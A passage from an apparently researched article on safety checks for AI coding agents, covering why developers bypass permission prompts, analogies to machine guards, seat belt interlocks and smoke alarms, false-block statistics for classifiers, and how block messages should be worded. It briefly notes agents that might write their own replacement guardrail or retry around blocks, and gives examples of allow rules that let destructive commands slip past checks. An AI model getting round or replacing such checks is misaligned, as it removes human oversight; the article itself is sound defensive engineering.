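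The case against such caution is mainly about the practical burden. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) quotes earlier doubts from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. In September, an OpenAI security engineer similarly said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need access to many different tools.

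OpenAI partly avoided this problem by building simulated websites and a large stored collection of web pages, so that models could practice using the internet without connecting to it. A smaller developer that couldn't afford to do the same would face a harder choice between stopping the work and leaving the connection open.

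## Why do people switch guardrails off?

People switch guardrails off mostly because a working guardrail gets in their way. A developer who is tired of a coding agent's permission requests can approve each one without reading it, write a standing exception so that the agent stops asking, or turn the checks off. In all three cases the company still officially has a guardrail. There is good evidence that people do each of these things, both with coding agents and with older safeguards such as seat belts, smoke alarms and machine guards. It is much less clear whether people also do them because a check has crashed.

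### Approving without reading

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked for approval before every shell command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A developer could face hundreds of these prompts in a day. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of them, and suggested that many people click through by reflex.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of that by itself. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a user who read every command and rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9%, which is more than real users approve.

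Anthropic contrasts this with the 39% of plans that users reject, which suggests people pay attention when they have something to decide. But the two rates don't measure the same thing, because a plan is a proposal for how to do the work, and users can reject one because it is clumsy or incomplete.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, mentioned earlier, is a better test because it included a command that every tester should have rejected. A research vendor recruited them for what it called a coding study and, partway through, replaced the command shown in a single permission prompt with a dangerous one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

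The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier caught 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding a person would have made almost no difference, at least in this setting.

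The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like people getting used to the prompts, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw the command late may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation for the misses, because about five in six testers missed the command even near the start.

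There are other reasons to be cautious about these results. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing by approving `rm -rf ./src`, though people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

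Anthropic's data from real sessions avoid the problem of borrowed code. Its researchers had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using the 0-to-10 harm scale described earlier. An action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result is in the same direction as the experiment's.

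### Standing exceptions

A Claude Code user can also write an allow rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule for shell commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

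A developer who has approved the same test script twenty times might add the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which lets the agent run any command that begins with `python`. That includes `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('src')"`, which deletes the source folder just as `rm -rf ./src` does. Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. A hook such as dcg would still examine the command, but the user would no longer see a prompt.

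Some exceptions are sensible. A rule that allows only `git status` removes a pointless prompt with almost no loss of protection, and may leave people more attention for the remaining prompts. But narrow rules are tedious to maintain, and a single broad rule avoids that trouble. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, described to Vorwerck a cycle of compiling lists of approved commands by hand and then watching Claude Code reject piped commands, which feed the output of one program into another.

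Broad rules also tend to outlast the task that prompted them. Auto mode suspends them, because a rule like `python:*` would let Python commands skip the classifier. But they stay in the settings file and take effect again as soon as the user changes mode. If the classifier breaks and the user switches to Manual mode to keep working, they may believe they are approving each action personally, while an old `python:*` rule lets Python commands run without approval.

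### Machine guards in German factories

Factories had trouble with exceptions to safety checks long before coding agents existed. A machine tool often has a guard door with a switch that stops the machine when the door opens. An operator who wants to work with the door open can bridge the switch or insert a spare key-like part, so the machine runs as if the door were shut.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, asked 940 people, mostly inspectors and workplace safety specialists, how common bypassing was in German metalworking. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of safeguards were out of action permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists who worked inside the companies gave a lower estimate, just under a third. The researchers relied on informed guesses because they judged that inspecting all of the roughly 133,000 companies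 concerned would be impractical.

The researchers also studied 202 cases in which inspectors had found a defeated safeguard or employees had pointed one out. The details are in the full German report, available from DGUV, the umbrella organization of Germany's accident insurers. When people defeated a safeguard for one kind of work, such as setting up the machine, they left it that way for automatic operation in more than two thirds of cases, even though respondents thought about 90% of these changes were quick to undo. Similarly, deleting an allow rule takes a few seconds, but nothing reminds the user to do it.

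Most of the operators didn't feel at risk. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. The researchers' explanation is that people who break a safety rule many times without an accident come to think that breaking it is harmless. Someone whose agent has run a thousand Python commands without incident could easily draw the same conclusion. About 5% of the operators didn't know that someone had deliberately disabled their machine's safeguard, so for them it was a silent failure.

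Some people had practical reasons for defeating safeguards. Operators said it let them work faster or see what the machine was doing, and about 9% said the work required it. For roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where people had defeated a safeguard for automatic operation or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with it in place. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the safeguard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) concludes that designers should give more attention to users' needs, so that users have less reason to defeat safety devices.

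A newer survey suggests the problem has persisted. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, draws on 839 responses from 2020 to 2022 across many industries. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Most believed the practice had declined over the previous decade. But in wood and metalworking, the closest match to the earlier survey, the estimate was 39.6%. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the first was about safeguards and the second about machines, and some respondents to the second came through trade fairs and social media.

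According to 63.3% of respondents, people most often defeated safeguards for fault-finding. Respondents also reported much less tampering with devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone interrupts a beam, than with movable guards. DGUV attributes this difference to light barriers being less of a hindrance. A safeguard can therefore provide strict protection without getting in people's way much.

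About half of the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or advised. Where managers tolerated defeated safeguards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to report an accident caused by one. Tolerance may encourage tampering, but badly designed machines may also increase both.

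### Turning the checks off

The most complete way to avoid a coding agent's prompts is to bypass its permission checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that does this, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. One way to enter the mode is an option named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so people who use that option have almost certainly seen the warning in its name.

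Some of these people may have had nothing to worry about. Anthropic recommends bypassing checks only in isolated environments, where a mistake can't reach anything valuable, and it doesn't say how many of the sessions ran in one. So people started at most 25% of sessions with checks bypassed and something to lose.

Vorwerck's customer interviews suggest that people are tempted to bypass checks when approval prompts become a burden. At Gusto, constant approval requests had slowed engineers down, and Anthropic says they were pushing people toward bypassing the checks. Engineers at Nuro hated "babysitting" the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou had started building a replacement for the prompts at Nuro, using a hook that sent each action to a small model. The model approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person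 through Slack.

Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their accounts are little help in judging how common the problem is. But they are fairly good evidence of what people dislike. Zhou was willing to build a safety check to get rid of the prompts, so his objection was to answering questions about routine work.

### The seat belt interlock

From August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have an interlock, which was much harder to ignore than a prompt because it kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The previous year's cars had only a warning light and a buzzer, and owners had kept these off by tying a knot in the belt or leaving it buckled behind the seat. The interlock therefore also checked that each person sat down before using the belt, according to the Transportation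 Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

At first the seat belt interlock worked well. In one study of six urban areas, 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. But people soon found ways around it. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) reports on observations in 19 cities and telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars. A third of the drivers said someone had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor in the seat. Another 13% said they tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back.

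Drivers who had disabled the interlock most often gave inconvenience, physical discomfort and short trips as their reasons. Only 5% of all drivers said they opposed it on principle. A further 23% or so wanted to disable it but hadn't. Nearly nine in ten of those said they had just never got around to it, so for many people the interlock stayed on only because removing it took some effort.

In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars were wearing both lap and shoulder belts. Westefeld and Phillips (1976) continued the observations in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* and found that this had fallen to 35% by June 1975.

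Even in June 1975, 43% of people in the 1974 cars, which had come with the unpopular interlock, wore at least a lap belt, compared with 20% in the 1973 cars, which had a milder check. Some of the difference came from a redesigned belt that joined the lap and shoulder parts, and it is impossible to say how much. Still, it goes too far to conclude that the interlock was so strict that it defeated itself.

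The 1975 cars allow a better comparison, because manufacturers sold them with different systems as the rules changed. For a short time, they disconnected the interlock but kept a light and buzzer that continued until the person sat down and buckled up. Later cars had a light and buzzer that stopped after four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips asked owners what system their car had come with, whether it was still intact and whether they usually wore a belt:

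| System when new | Still intact | Usually wore a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 52% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 80% | 70% |
| Brief light and buzzer | 96% | 33% |
| No warning system | Not applicable | 24% |

Nearly every car with the brief warning still had it, but it did little to increase belt use. The interlock increased belt use more, even though owners had removed it from almost half of the cars. The continuous warning increased it most, perhaps because it was hard to ignore but never kept anyone from driving. Owners weren't randomly assigned to these systems, and those with the brief warning had owned their cars for about three months less than those with the interlock. But the four systems ranked in the same order when observers watched some of the same drivers on the road.

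Many people resented the interlock, and some wrote to their representatives. In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or any buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. New cars therefore came without the interlock, even for people who would have left it alone. In the 1975 report, 54% of drivers had neither disabled it nor admitted to tricking it. The brief warning that replaced it did little to increase belt use. In a later study of rental cars, 13.1% of drivers with the warning wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

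The backlash was partly foreseeable. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that NHTSA had funded before requiring the interlock. In that study, also of rental cars, a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, and drivers with the interlock used belts barely more often than drivers with only a light and buzzer.

### Smoke alarms

The seat belt surveys can't fully separate the effect of the device from the effect of who owned it. The evidence on smoke alarms is more reliable because researchers have randomly assigned different types to households.

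Two types of smoke alarm are common. An ionization alarm goes off when smoke disturbs a small electric current inside it, and a photoelectric alarm goes off when smoke scatters a beam of light. *Not all smoke alarms created equal* (2008), a press account of a trial in King County, Washington, says that the ionization type gave more nuisance alarms, often because of cooking. Most American households had the ionization type.

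*Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality* covered 761 households with low to middle incomes. Nine months after installation, 20% of the ionization alarms didn't work, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. The difference remained at 15 months. For both types, the most common reason for failure was a missing or disconnected battery.

Because the alarms were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to come from one group being more careless. If 80% of ionization alarms and 95% of photoelectric alarms are working, a working ionization alarm would have to detect about 19% more fires to protect as many homes.

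A smaller study, *Ionization and photoelectric smoke alarms in rural Alaskan homes*, also supports the link between nuisance alarms and disconnection. Homes with ionization alarms had more than eight times the false-alarm rate of homes with photoelectric ones. After six months, residents had disconnected 11 of the ionization alarms (19%) and two of the photoelectric ones (4%). These numbers are small but fit the larger trial well. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also expects that fewer people would disable their alarms if there were fewer nuisance alarms.

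A nuisance smoke alarm is like a false block, except that it doesn't stop anyone from cooking. If people will disconnect a device that only makes noise, they will probably tolerate even fewer false blocks from a guardrail that stops their work.

### Do people remove a check because it broke?

None of these studies was designed to answer this question. Claude Code's prompts came from a permission system that was working as intended. The smoke alarms were reacting to something in the air, even if it only came from cooking, and the interlock mostly stopped drivers who hadn't fastened their seat belts. The evidence shows that people get rid of working checks that annoy or hinder them.

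The argument for failing open assumes that people react to a crashed check that blocks them as they do to false blocks. This is plausible, because a crashed hook that fails closed can block every command, which is more disruptive than most false blocks. But people may react differently to an obvious fault. If a hook fails because `jq` is missing, they can repair it or ask a colleague to, and then keep using it, which isn't an option when a check is annoying by design.

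The seat belt interlock comes closest to providing direct evidence, because it sometimes broke. In interviews by Westefeld and Phillips, 19% of drivers reported a malfunction. The most common, reported by 9% of all drivers interviewed, was that the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. Only 2% reported the opposite fault, a car that started without the belt, so the interlock failed closed far more often than it failed open.

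Malfunctions weren't among the main reasons drivers gave for disabling or tricking the interlock. Even if every driver whose car had wrongly refused to start then disabled the interlock, that would account for only 9 of the 33 percentage points, so most of the people who disabled it must have had some other reason.

The true share could still be substantial, because some drivers may have described a faulty interlock as "inconvenient". About 4% of all drivers said that they or a relative had corrected a malfunction, and some may have done so by pulling out the plug. Malfunctions and disabling also became more common as the cars got older. Among people who had owned their car for up to six months, 17% reported a malfunction and 30% a disabled interlock, while after 15 to 18 months the figures were 26% and 40%. Broken interlocks could have caused some of the increase in disabling, but so could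 drivers learning from friends how to do it.

This makes needless prompts and false blocks the more urgent problem for a team that worries about developers switching off its guardrail. The risk that a crashed check will lead people to disable the guardrail is a reasonable argument for failing open, but so far it is supported only by analogy. The makers of coding agents could test it by comparing how often people disable a hook soon after a block caused by a crash and soon after an ordinary false block.

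## How many false blocks can a guardrail afford?

A guardrail should make very few false blocks if a person has to deal with them. Nearly everything a coding agent does is harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless actions can produce far more false blocks than correct ones. In the example below, a check that wrongly stops one harmless action in 100 is wrong in about 11 of every 12 blocks. More false blocks are acceptable if the agent handles them itself by finding another way to do the work.

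### Why an accurate check is usually wrong when it blocks

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the check catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as auto mode did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Out of a million actions, 1,000 are dangerous and the check blocks 890 of them. If it also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless actions, it makes 9,990 false blocks. Only 890 of its 10,880 blocks, or 8%, are correct.

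| False-block rate | Correct blocks | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 890 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.4% | 890 | 3,996 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 890 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 890 | 100 | 90% |

More generally, let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the check catches, and *w* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

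*p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

When dangerous actions are rare and *w* equals *p* × *c* (about 0.09% here), about half of the blocks are correct. For nine in ten to be correct, *w* has to be about a ninth of *p* × *c*, or roughly 0.01%.

Catching more of the dangerous actions barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. A check that caught all 1,000 of them but still wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless ones would be right in 9% of its blocks instead of 8%. False blocks would still far outnumber correct ones because there are 999 times as many harmless actions as dangerous ones.

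The result also depends heavily on *p*. If one action in 100 is dangerous, as might be true for an agent cleaning up a production database, 47% of blocks are correct at a 1% false-block rate. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the check needs a false-block rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 90% of its blocks to be correct. The same guardrail's blocks can be fairly trustworthy on one project and nearly always wrong on another.

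A developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would see about ten false blocks daily at the 1% rate, one at 0.1%, and one every two working weeks at 0.01%. The developer loses more time as false blocks increase, but their trust in the next block probably depends more on how many earlier blocks were correct.

### What people do with unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, psychologists tried to confirm and measure the "cry-wolf effect", in which false alarms lead people to stop responding. They had 138 undergraduates work on a demanding task while alarms went off that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Probability matching means responding to about the same share of alarms as you expect to be true, so someone who expects a quarter of the alarms to be true responds to about a quarter of them.

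Matching your response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if you can't tell the true alarms from the false ones. Every alarm is then equally likely to be true, so it is best to respond to all of them if ignoring a real emergency would be harmful enough, and to none if it wouldn't. Someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms ignores, on average, three quarters of the real emergencies.

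Suppose a developer can override a guardrail's blocks, and the share they respect matches the share that are correct. With a 1% false-block rate, 8% of blocks are correct, so the developer respects 8% of them. The guardrail catches 89% of dangerous actions, but only about 7% of all dangerous actions stay blocked. That share rises to 42% at a false-block rate of 0.1% and to 80% at 0.01%. In this example, false blocks undo much of the guardrail's protection even though it catches the same share of dangerous actions.

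This is probably too pessimistic for a coding agent. The students had to rely on lights and sounds, whereas a developer can read the blocked command and will often see whether it is dangerous. In other laboratory experiments, most participants ignored many alarms when at most half were true, but this effect shrank dramatically when they could check whether an alarm was valid. dcg offers something similar with `dcg explain`, which shows which rule matched a blocked command and why.

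Researchers distinguish compliance, acting when an alarm goes off, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should damage only compliance, and misses should damage only reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. In the version they published in 2007, misses affected only reliance, but false alarms lowered both.

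False blocks could therefore make a developer reluctant to leave the agent alone, even when the guardrail allows its actions. That would be a mistake in the example above, because only about one in 9,000 of the actions the check allows is dangerous. A little extra watching has some benefit, since no check catches everything, but it uses up the time the guardrail was supposed to save.

### The rates that AI checks achieve

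Auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% was measured on the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic reached that rate by running the classifier in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. It wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. The flagged actions go to a second stage, which reads the same material but reasons before deciding, and this lowers the rate to 0.4%.

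If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 1% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with about 17% of the final blocks. The second stage removes around 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets some dangerous actions through. On the 52 real cases mentioned earlier, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be as low as 10% or as high as 30%.

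Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions include a denial, which allows a rough check on the 0.4% false-block rate. At that rate, false blocks alone would produce the 10% figure if sessions averaged about 26 actions. If Gusto's sessions are much longer, its false-block rate must be lower, or its false blocks must be concentrated in a few sessions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found a much higher false-block rate, 31.9% on the 160 actions that reached the classifier. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running and deploying software. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open what exactly the agent should change, how far the effects might spread or how risky the work was. A careful colleague might also hesitate over many of these requests, so the result is weak evidence about routine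 programming. But it suggests that a developer who gives vague instructions will see many more false blocks than Anthropic's figure implies.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a third false-block rate for auto mode, 3.9%. The researchers built pairs of tasks in which the user's request and the agent's command were identical, but the program that the command ran was destructive in one and harmless in the other. They counted a false block when an approver stopped the command that completed one of the 102 harmless tasks. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the 3.9% is the rate for auto mode's rules applied by another company's model.

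The other approvers in that test show why a false-block rate means little without a catch rate. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, made no false blocks, but it didn't block any of the dangerous commands either. TS-Guard, which is designed for tool calls, blocked 8.8% of the harmless tasks and 8.8% of the dangerous ones, so it did no better than blocking tasks at random at that rate.

Checks on what goes into an agent vary just as widely. *SkillGate* (2026) compares scanners for malicious skill files, which contain instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. On the same 1,500 harmless files, one scanner raised 756 false alarms, another raised 261, and the researchers' own tool, SkillGate, raised 17. Adding a language model to the second scanner cut its false alarms to 11 at its best threshold. A team could avoid turning every false alarm into a false block by blocking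 only the files that a scanner rates as high or critical in severity. *SkillGate* reports the false-alarm rate at those severities separately.

*Parallax* (2026) reports that its system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in the default configuration and 18 (36%) in the strictest. Fourteen of those 18 blocks came from a small classifier trained to recognize prompt injections, which are instructions that someone plants in text to hijack an agent. The classifier had learned from injected text rather than from agents' actions. It labeled ordinary emails, web requests and file changes as injections with a confidence of 1.00, so raising the confidence threshold wouldn't have helped. The default configuration skips this classifier for the kinds of action it handles badly and sends them to a language model instead.

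The other four false blocks came from the language model. It treats shell commands the same way in both configurations, and the researchers attribute these blocks to variation in its answers between runs. The default configuration's perfect score was therefore partly luck, since it might have blocked a few of the same commands on another run.

### Why the rates can't be compared

| Check | Harmless cases came from | Counted per | False-block rate |
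|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode (Anthropic) | Employees' ordinary work | Action | 0.4% |
| Auto mode (Ji and colleagues) | Deliberately ambiguous requests | Action | 31.9% |
| Auto mode with an OpenAI model (Wu and colleagues) | Harmless twins of dangerous tasks | Task | 3.9% |
| *SkillGate* | Harmless skill files | File | 1.13% |
| *Parallax*, default | Legitimate actions | Action | 0% |
| *Parallax*, strictest | The same actions | Action | 36% |

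The three figures for auto mode differ by a factor of about 80. This seems to be mostly because the tests use different kinds of harmless cases. One uses ordinary work, which consists largely of commands that no sensible check would stop. The other two consist almost entirely of cases that look suspicious or unclear.

A guardrail's false-block rate also depends on whether it is counted per action or per session. A check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions will make at least one false block in about 33% of 100-action sessions, if its errors are independent.

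Small tests also can't establish a very low false-block rate. If a check makes no false blocks on *n* harmless actions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 50 actions in *Parallax*, that is about 6%. To show that a check wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless actions, a tester would need about 30,000 of them with no false blocks, and none of these tests is that large.

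A team can get a more useful number by running its own past commands through a new check before switching it on. dcg makes this fairly easy with `dcg test`, which shows whether a command would be blocked without running it. The result would at least reflect the team's own mix of work.

### When the agent handles the block

By the earlier calculation, most of auto mode's blocks could be false, but Anthropic considers the system usable because Claude usually finds another way. The user then doesn't have to do anything, so the cry-wolf effect is less likely.

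The user has to step in once Claude Code reaches its limit of 20 blocks in a session or three in a row. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions reviewed by the classifier. At 1% it would take 2,000 actions, and at the first stage's 8.5% only about 235. If every request were as ambiguous as those in the independent test, it would take about 63.

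The limit of three blocks in a row may matter more in practice. If errors were independent, a 0.4% error rate would almost never produce three consecutive false blocks. But an agent with a legitimate task may respond to a false block by trying something similar, and the classifier is then likely to make the same mistake again.

### Cutting false blocks with context

To reduce false blocks without causing more misses, developers have to give the check more information.

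dcg works out which parts of a command the shell will actually run, which is why it allows `grep "rm -rf"`. In `bash -c "git reset --hard"`, the dangerous text is also inside quotation marks, but `bash -c` runs whatever it receives, so dcg blocks it. A check that skipped everything in quotation marks would miss the second command. If dcg can't tell how the shell will treat a piece of text, it assumes that the shell will run it.

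dcg also looks for known safe forms of a command before it looks for destructive ones. For example, `git checkout -b feature` creates a new branch and harms nothing, while `git checkout -- file.txt` throws away uncommitted changes to a file. According to *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, distinguishing executed text from quoted text significantly reduces false blocks, but its developers don't put a number on that claim.

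These rules depend on the command but not on the project. dcg blocks `rm -rf` nearly everywhere outside temporary folders, so it blocks both `rm -rf ./build` and `rm -rf ./src`. The first is a false block when a developer has asked the agent to delete old build files. dcg's developers show how to add an exception for exactly that command in one project. This exception is much narrower than `python:*`, and it prevents a false block each time the agent cleans up.

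In one situation, dcg's rules depend on the state of the project. A Git rebase reapplies a developer's changes on top of a newer version of the code. It can fail halfway, and the usual fix is to discard the leftover changes with `git checkout -- .` or `git restore`. dcg normally blocks both commands, so agents repeatedly had to ask a person to run them.

dcg now allows these two commands while Git's own files show that a rebase is in progress. If the rebase has finished but the files are still a mess, running `dcg rebase-recover` permits one such command within the next two minutes. Other destructive commands, including `git reset --hard`, stay blocked throughout.

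In the earlier formula, *p* is lower during a failed rebase, because a command that discards changes is then much more likely to be a repair than a mistake. Most blocks would therefore be false. Relaxing the check still carries a risk, since the same command can throw away edits that someone wanted to keep.

Choosing the right information for a model is harder, because more text can make its decisions worse. Anthropic tried giving auto mode's classifier only the agent's tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Adding Claude's own messages and the output of its tools made the results worse. Anthropic settled on the tool calls and the user's messages. It has since added the project's Git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, which shows whether there are uncommitted changes to lose.

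Wu and colleagues went further and let the model see what a command does. Their example is `make clean && make`, which is meant to delete old build files and rebuild the program. The files it deletes depend on a file called the Makefile. In one project, it removes only `build/`, while in another it removes `src/` and the Git history. The two commands are identical, so no check that reads only the command can block one and allow the other.

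The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox without network access and records what changed. A model then compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper keeps or undoes them. Giving the model this record cut the share of harmless tasks it wrongly blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and fewer of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

Other kinds of context didn't have this effect. Given only the command, the model wrongly blocked 52.0% of the harmless tasks. Giving it the whole conversation prevented more harm but raised that rate to 61.8%. The rate stayed at 61.8% when the model was asked to predict the command's effects instead of observing them, because its predictions were still uncertain.

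The 1.0% rate comes from one false block in 102 tasks that the researchers built themselves, so the true rate could be around 5%. Running the command first adds only about half a second if Caper allows it and a second and a half if Caper blocks it. But the method depends on being able to undo the command. Caper can restore a deleted folder, but it can't recall an email, so it has to cut off the network and judge the command from the attempt.

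## What should a block message say?

A block message should state what the check stopped, which rule it applied and why, what the agent can do instead, and how to get an exception. It should also say whether the check reached a verdict or broke down. An agent usually keeps working after a block and relies mostly on this message to decide what to do next. In the experiments so far, most of the reduction in harm comes from the block itself, while a good explanation makes agents somewhat better at choosing their next step.

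### Rewriting "permission denied"

Suppose a user asked an agent to delete old build files, the agent proposes `rm -rf ./src`, and the hook blocks it with only the words "permission denied". The agent can't tell what was wrong with the command. It may mistake the block for a file-permission error, because operating systems print the same words when a user lacks the rights to a file. The usual fixes for that error are changing the file's permissions or running the command as an administrator, and neither is a good response to a safety rule.

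Here is a better message, invented for a project where someone has already added an exception for `rm -rf ./build`:

| Part | Text for the agent |
|---|---|
| Verdict or malfunction | The safety check is working and has blocked this command. |
| What it stopped | `rm -rf ./src` did not run. No files changed. |
| Rule | Rule: recursive-delete. |
| Reason | `./src` holds the source code, and three files in it have uncommitted changes. |
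| Alternative | The old build files are in `./build`. This project permits `rm -rf ./build`. |
| Exception | Deleting `./src` by any method needs the user's approval. |

A block message should say whether the check rejected the command or failed to run, because the agent should change its plan after a rejection but may not need to after a failure. If `jq` is missing and the hook fails closed, the message could read: "The safety check could not run because `jq` is missing. This command has not been checked. A person needs to repair the check." The last sentence is there because coding agents tend to fix problems they find, and an agent told only that a hook's script is missing might write its own guardrail to replace it.

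Claude Code supplies part of this automatically. When `onFailure` causes a block, Claude Code adds to the error message that the hook failed or timed out, followed by the hook's own error output. If a hook catches its own errors and exits with 2, Claude Code treats the result as an ordinary block, so the developer has to write in the message that the hook failed.

A block message should say what the hook stopped. One tool call can contain several commands, such as running the tests and then deleting a folder. The hook stops the whole call, so the agent needs to know that the tests didn't run either. But if a command contains a password or an API key, repeating it in the message may put the secret in a log. dcg's file scanner has an option that hides quoted text for this reason.

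A block message should give the stable name of the rule that fired, so that a person can look up the rule, count how often it fires and write a narrow exception. dcg uses names such as `core.git:reset-hard`.

The reason should describe the consequence of running the command. If an agent picked the wrong folder, telling it "`./src` holds the source code" will probably help, whereas "This command contains `rm -rf`" is accurate but won't.

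The alternative that a block message suggests has to work. *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)* shows the message for `git reset --hard HEAD~5`, a command that moves a project back five commits and discards uncommitted changes. The message gives the reason for the block, repeats the command and suggests saving the changes with `git stash` first. That is good advice for a person, but an agent that stashes the changes and retries the reset will apparently get the same block and the same suggestion, because dcg's rule for this command doesn't take the stash into account.

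A better tip would include a command that finishes the job, such as `git reset --keep`. This command aborts if it would overwrite uncommitted changes, and it isn't on dcg's published list of destructive commands. A developer can catch suggestions that would themselves be blocked by running every suggested command through the check before putting it in a message.

**Exception.** The agent needs to know that approval is possible and who can give it. It doesn't need the means to approve itself.

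### Different texts for the agent and the person

A Claude Code hook that blocks a tool call with exit code 2 writes its message to standard error. According to Anthropic, Claude receives this text as the tool's error, after a prefix that identifies the event, the tool and the hook's command. The model therefore sees the correction where it would see a compiler error, and can use it to plan its next step.

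If a hook exits with 0 and denies the call in JSON, Claude never sees the hook's error output, so the explanation has to be in the JSON too. If a developer switches from exit codes to JSON but leaves the explanation in the error output, the check will still block calls, but Claude won't see the reason.

JSON also lets a hook send separate text to the user, in `systemMessage`, and to Claude, in `additionalContext`. The text for Claude doesn't appear as a chat message. If either exceeds 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and substitutes the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. A hook that attaches a long log should therefore put the correction first.

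For `additionalContext`, Anthropic recommends factual statements over commands. Text that resembles a system instruction from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defenses against prompt injection, and Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it. The advice probably applies to correction messages too. "Deleting `./src` by any method needs the user's approval" is a fact about the project, whereas "SYSTEM: you must not delete `./src`" looks like something an attacker would write.

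Who reads the message can also depend on what the hook blocks. When a hook blocks a user's prompt rather than a tool call, the user sees the reason and Claude doesn't. If a team reuses one script for both events, the user could see a message meant for Claude that says to ask the user for approval.

The agent reading the message has to find another way to do its task, while the person has to decide whether to allow an exception. Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they saw among ordinary prompts, so a request for an exception should probably look different from those prompts and start with what the person could lose ("three files with uncommitted changes") rather than the command.

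### A one-time code

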